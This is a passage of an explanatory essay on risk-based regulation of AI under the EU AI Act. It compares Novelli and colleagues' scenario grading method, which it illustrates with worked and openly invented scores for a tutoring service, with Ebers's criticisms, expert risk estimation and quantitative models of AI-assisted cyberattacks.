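- Exposure, what the hazard could reach, such as houses on a flood plain.
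- Vulnerability, what makes those people or things easy to harm, such as residents too poor to repair their homes.
- Response, the measures that already reduce the risk, such as a dyke.

Each component has "drivers", or individual causes, which can add up, make one another worse or trigger one another. For instance, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend might have been trained on biased data. If nobody can inspect how it reaches its predictions, the bias is harder to find and does more damage. Judges who don't understand the software and trust it too much increase the damage further.

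Novelli and colleagues also count risks from outside the system, such as unclear liability rules, and risks that regulation creates, such as the loss of a useful product.

The group's own example of a general-purpose model is a chatbot like ChatGPT:

| Component | Drivers for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Opaque workings, the size of the dataset, poor or misused training data |
| Exposure | Copyright in the training data, people's privacy |
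| Vulnerability | Ethnicity, gender, wealth, age, education |
| Response | Data standards, transparency, bias checks, human oversight, noise in the training data to keep personal details from leaking |

This is a useful checklist, but the group doesn't give the chatbot a likelihood, a severity or a grade. The example also leaves out who is using the chatbot and what for, which is the information the method is supposed to add.

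### From components to a grade

Hazard and response together determine how likely the harm is. Hazard, exposure and vulnerability determine how severe it would be. The assessor then looks up the grade in a table:

| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
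| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

Suppose a company puts one language model into two products, a translation tool for office emails and a tutoring service for twelve-year-olds. Novelli and colleagues give no formula for turning the components into a likelihood and a severity, so the formula here is invented, like the scores. Hazard is the chance that a user gets a badly misleading answer within three months. Response is the chance that somebody catches the mistake in time. The likelihood of harm is then

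hazard × (1 − response)

Exposure and vulnerability get 0 to 2 points each. Their sum gives the severity, from 0 for negligible to 4 for major.

| | Translation tool | Tutoring service | Tutoring service with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Exposure | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Vulnerability | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Response | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Likelihood | 48% | 54% | 18% |
| Severity | Light | Serious | Serious |
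| Grade | Limited | High | Minimal |

The two original products fall in the same likelihood column, so their grades differ because of severity. More is at stake in a child's education than in an office email, and children are worse at spotting mistakes.

The company then adds a checker that compares each explanation with the school's textbook and sends doubtful ones to a teacher. This changes only the response score, which lowers the grade from high to minimal. A company that makes its product safer therefore gets lighter duties, whereas under the AI Act's list, a hiring tool has the same duties even if it is better built.

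But the result is also rather odd. The row for serious harm has no "limited" cell, so the grade falls two levels. If the checker caught 60% of the mistakes instead of 70%, the likelihood would be 24% and the service would still be high-risk. The improved tutor also gets a lower grade than the translation tool, despite its 18% chance of serious harm. And because a minimal grade carries almost no duties, the company would no longer have to keep the checker that lowered its grade.

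### Weighing the grade against competing values

Novelli and colleagues add a second step, which might catch some of these mistakes. It uses a formula by the legal theorist Robert Alexy to check whether a grade is too strict or too lenient:

weight = (I × A) / (C × B)

I is how much the grade's restrictions interfere with the value the system serves, and A is how important that value is in general. C is how important it is to protect a competing value in this case, and B is how important that competing value is in general. The possible scores are 1, 2, 4 and 16, though two of the group's sample calculations use an 8. A result between 1 and 4 is acceptable. A result above 4 suggests the rules are too strict, and one below 1 suggests they are too lenient.

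In the group's example, software that predicts reoffending is graded "unacceptable". The software serves public safety, which scores 4, and a ban would interfere with public safety as much as possible, which scores 16. The competing value is the principle that courts punish people for their own guilt, which scores 4 for both C and B. The result is (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4, so the ban narrowly passes.

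If an assessor gave the competing value a general importance of 2, the result would be 8 and the ban would fail. With the original scores, the high-risk grade also passes, because its interference score of 4 makes the result 1. Banning the software and allowing it under strict rules therefore both pass the test, and an assessor would need another way to choose between them.

Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fix binding numerical values for rights in advance. They use numbers mainly for clarity and would also accept comparisons without them.

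### Ebers's criticism of the AI Act

Ebers (2024), a law professor at the University of Tartu in Estonia, agrees in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Act's categories are too rigid. The technology industry association CCIA Europe supported the research, which he describes as independent.

He objects that the Act uses a closed list of typical uses instead of classifying systems case by case. It can therefore cover harmless tools, such as software that finds duplicate records, because somebody uses them in a listed field. Their providers can claim an exemption, but they have to justify it. Yet robots that chat with elderly people in care largely escape regulation unless they are medical devices, even though they can affect those people's mental health. The second example is stronger, because an exempt provider only has to keep a file and register its product,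 while the robot's maker may have no duty under the Act to assess its risks.

Ebers also finds little evidence behind the list. The Commission relied heavily on a public consultation with closed questions and suggested answers, although it admitted that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce. Neither the Act nor its supporting documents explain how lawmakers chose the listed areas. One possible defence is precaution. *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats it as one of the principles behind the Act. Lawmakers may reasonably act before they have good data, but they could have explained their choices.

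His third complaint is that the Act doesn't weigh risks against benefits. An opaque system for diagnosing disease may be more accurate than one that doctors can fully understand. European medical device law lets a manufacturer argue that the extra accuracy is worth the opacity. According to Ebers, it isn't clear whether the AI Act does.

He thinks the Commission could repair much of this without a new law:

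- It could add or remove listed uses and change the exemptions, based on evidence and a published method.
- It could treat benefits as a separate test. At present they are only one of many factors when the Commission changes the list.
- It could issue guidelines that ask less of predictable software than of systems that learn.
- It could revise the computing threshold for general-purpose models or add benchmarks to it.

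In a longer version of the paper, Ebers also proposes revising the laws for particular sectors.

Little of this has happened so far. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 explain the list but don't let a provider exempt its product by showing that it is safe. Lawmakers did move machinery to a separate regime that year, which dealt with one overlap that Ebers had criticised.

Ebers doubts that anyone can measure violations of fundamental rights in degrees, since an act is either lawful or unlawful. This argument also counts against Novelli and colleagues. If the tutoring service discriminated against dyslexic pupils, an 18% likelihood would not make that lawful. Risk estimates also tend to be based on the average person, so they can hide severe harm to a few. Novelli and colleagues could answer that the grade only determines how many precautions a company must take beforehand, and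 that courts would still judge any violation.

### Who chooses the scenarios?

Under the most ambitious version of the proposal, the Commission would name the main drivers for each field and the general importance of each value. National authorities would then build the scenarios and assign the grades. In a more modest version, companies would use the method for their own risk management.

Companies might leave out awkward scenarios. The tutoring company would surely consider wrong answers in mathematics, but it might forget that a pupil could tell the tutor about self-harm. The EU's code of practice also leaves the choice of risk scenarios largely to providers.

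*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there are no objective criteria for a "sufficient" set of scenarios. If assessors miss some of the ways a system could cause harm, their estimate of the total risk is only a lower bound. Jackson and colleagues consider a lower bound good enough for comparing safeguards, but less suitable for setting a threshold, where the worst case matters more.

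*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a more systematic way to search for scenarios. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. They ask how each could lead to harm and rate the results on a six-level severity scale. This makes it harder to overlook a whole type of danger, but it gives them no way to know when they have found enough scenarios.

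### Can anyone check the scores?

These scores are hard to check because there is little data on past harm, a problem that providers also face under the code of practice. Even the probability of ordinary failures is hard to work out from a system's design. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) calls this an open problem, because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

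Experts can supply the missing scores, but they may not agree closely enough. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes ratings of how vulnerable 14 sectors are to 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. It counts a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers are within one point of the median. If the median is 3, experts who answered 2 and experts who answered 4 could be part of the same consensus. In the tutoring example, which uses a coarser scale, one more point for vulnerability would move the original service from high-risk to banned.

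Jackson and colleagues suggest varying each score to see how much the result changes. This would have exposed the problem with the checker, where the difference between 60% and 70% moved the grade by two levels, but it can't show which figure is right.

Rare disasters are the hardest to score. The table by Novelli and colleagues puts everything from a one-in-a-million chance to a 19% chance in the same column, and they don't say what period these chances cover. A system with a 19% chance of causing major harm would be rated only limited-risk. Narrower columns would fix this, but then somebody would have to estimate very small probabilities. By the arithmetic used for the 3,000 refusals in the code of practice example, confirming a rate below one in a million would take about three million attempts.

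### A test on cyberattacks

The most detailed recent attempt to put numbers on such scenarios concerns criminals who use AI for hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack. Each one estimates the damage per year:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

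They estimated these factors first for attackers without AI, then for attackers with AI systems that reach certain scores on two hacking benchmarks. The AI systems of the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, but no single factor explained the increase in all seven.

Human experts supplied the estimates of AI's effect for only one scenario. Nine of them gave their figures, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. These differences multiply, so if one expert's figure is twice another's for each of the four factors, their totals differ by a factor of 16.

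For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert reviewed the results. Where they could compare the two, the models' probability estimates were close to the humans', but their quantity estimates were often lower. The models' estimates also had less uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues, who include Murray, warn that using AI to estimate the risks of the same kind of AI is circular.

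Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. The results may still be useful for comparisons, since two models can give different estimates of the total damage but both predict that the same safeguard would reduce it most. But a legal category with a cutoff at 20% depends on the exact number.

### Small firms and legal certainty

Novelli and colleagues concede that their method could at first discourage companies from investing in AI. They expect better-fitting rules to save money later, but they don't measure either effect. To reduce the cost, they suggest official lists of the main drivers, automation, and a trial with a few companies.

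A small firm that sells three products, each in four settings, and reviews every scenario twice a year would need 24 assessments. At five working days each, they would take 120 days, more than half of one employee's working year. Under the AI Act, the firm might only have to check three products against a list. The firm may also lack the expertise to do the scenario assessments. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, including Novelli, warn in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) that smaller companies in particular may be unprepared to apply fundamental rights directly.

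Grading by scenario also makes the law less predictable. Novelli and colleagues admit that a list makes systems easier to approve and monitor, and that critics could expect their method to be enforced unevenly across the EU. If the French authority put the improved tutor's likelihood at 18% and the German one put it at 24%, the service would be minimal-risk in France and high-risk in Germany. The Commission and the EU's courts could settle such differences, but a small firm might go out of business before they did.

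Ferrigno and colleagues partly address this with "definitional balancing", in which whoever decides a case also states a rule for similar ones. They imagine a university that uses AI to award scholarships. If students consent to the use of their data, the system promotes their privacy. If the university skips consent and selects by income, the system promotes social assistance but weakens privacy. An authority could rule on when that trade-off is acceptable, and other universities could rely on the ruling. After enough rulings, though, they would form another list, longer and more precise than the present one.

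A compromise would be to keep the list as a presumption that companies could rebut with evidence about their own product. The AI Act already does something similar for models above the computing threshold. Novelli and colleagues hoped to use their method this way, because a 2023 draft of the Act made high-risk status depend on whether a system posed a "significant risk". The final Act has the four fixed exemptions instead.

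The method fits more easily into the risk management that the Act requires after a system has been classified as high-risk. A wrong score could still lead the provider to choose a poor safeguard, but the provider would have to manage the risk whatever the score.
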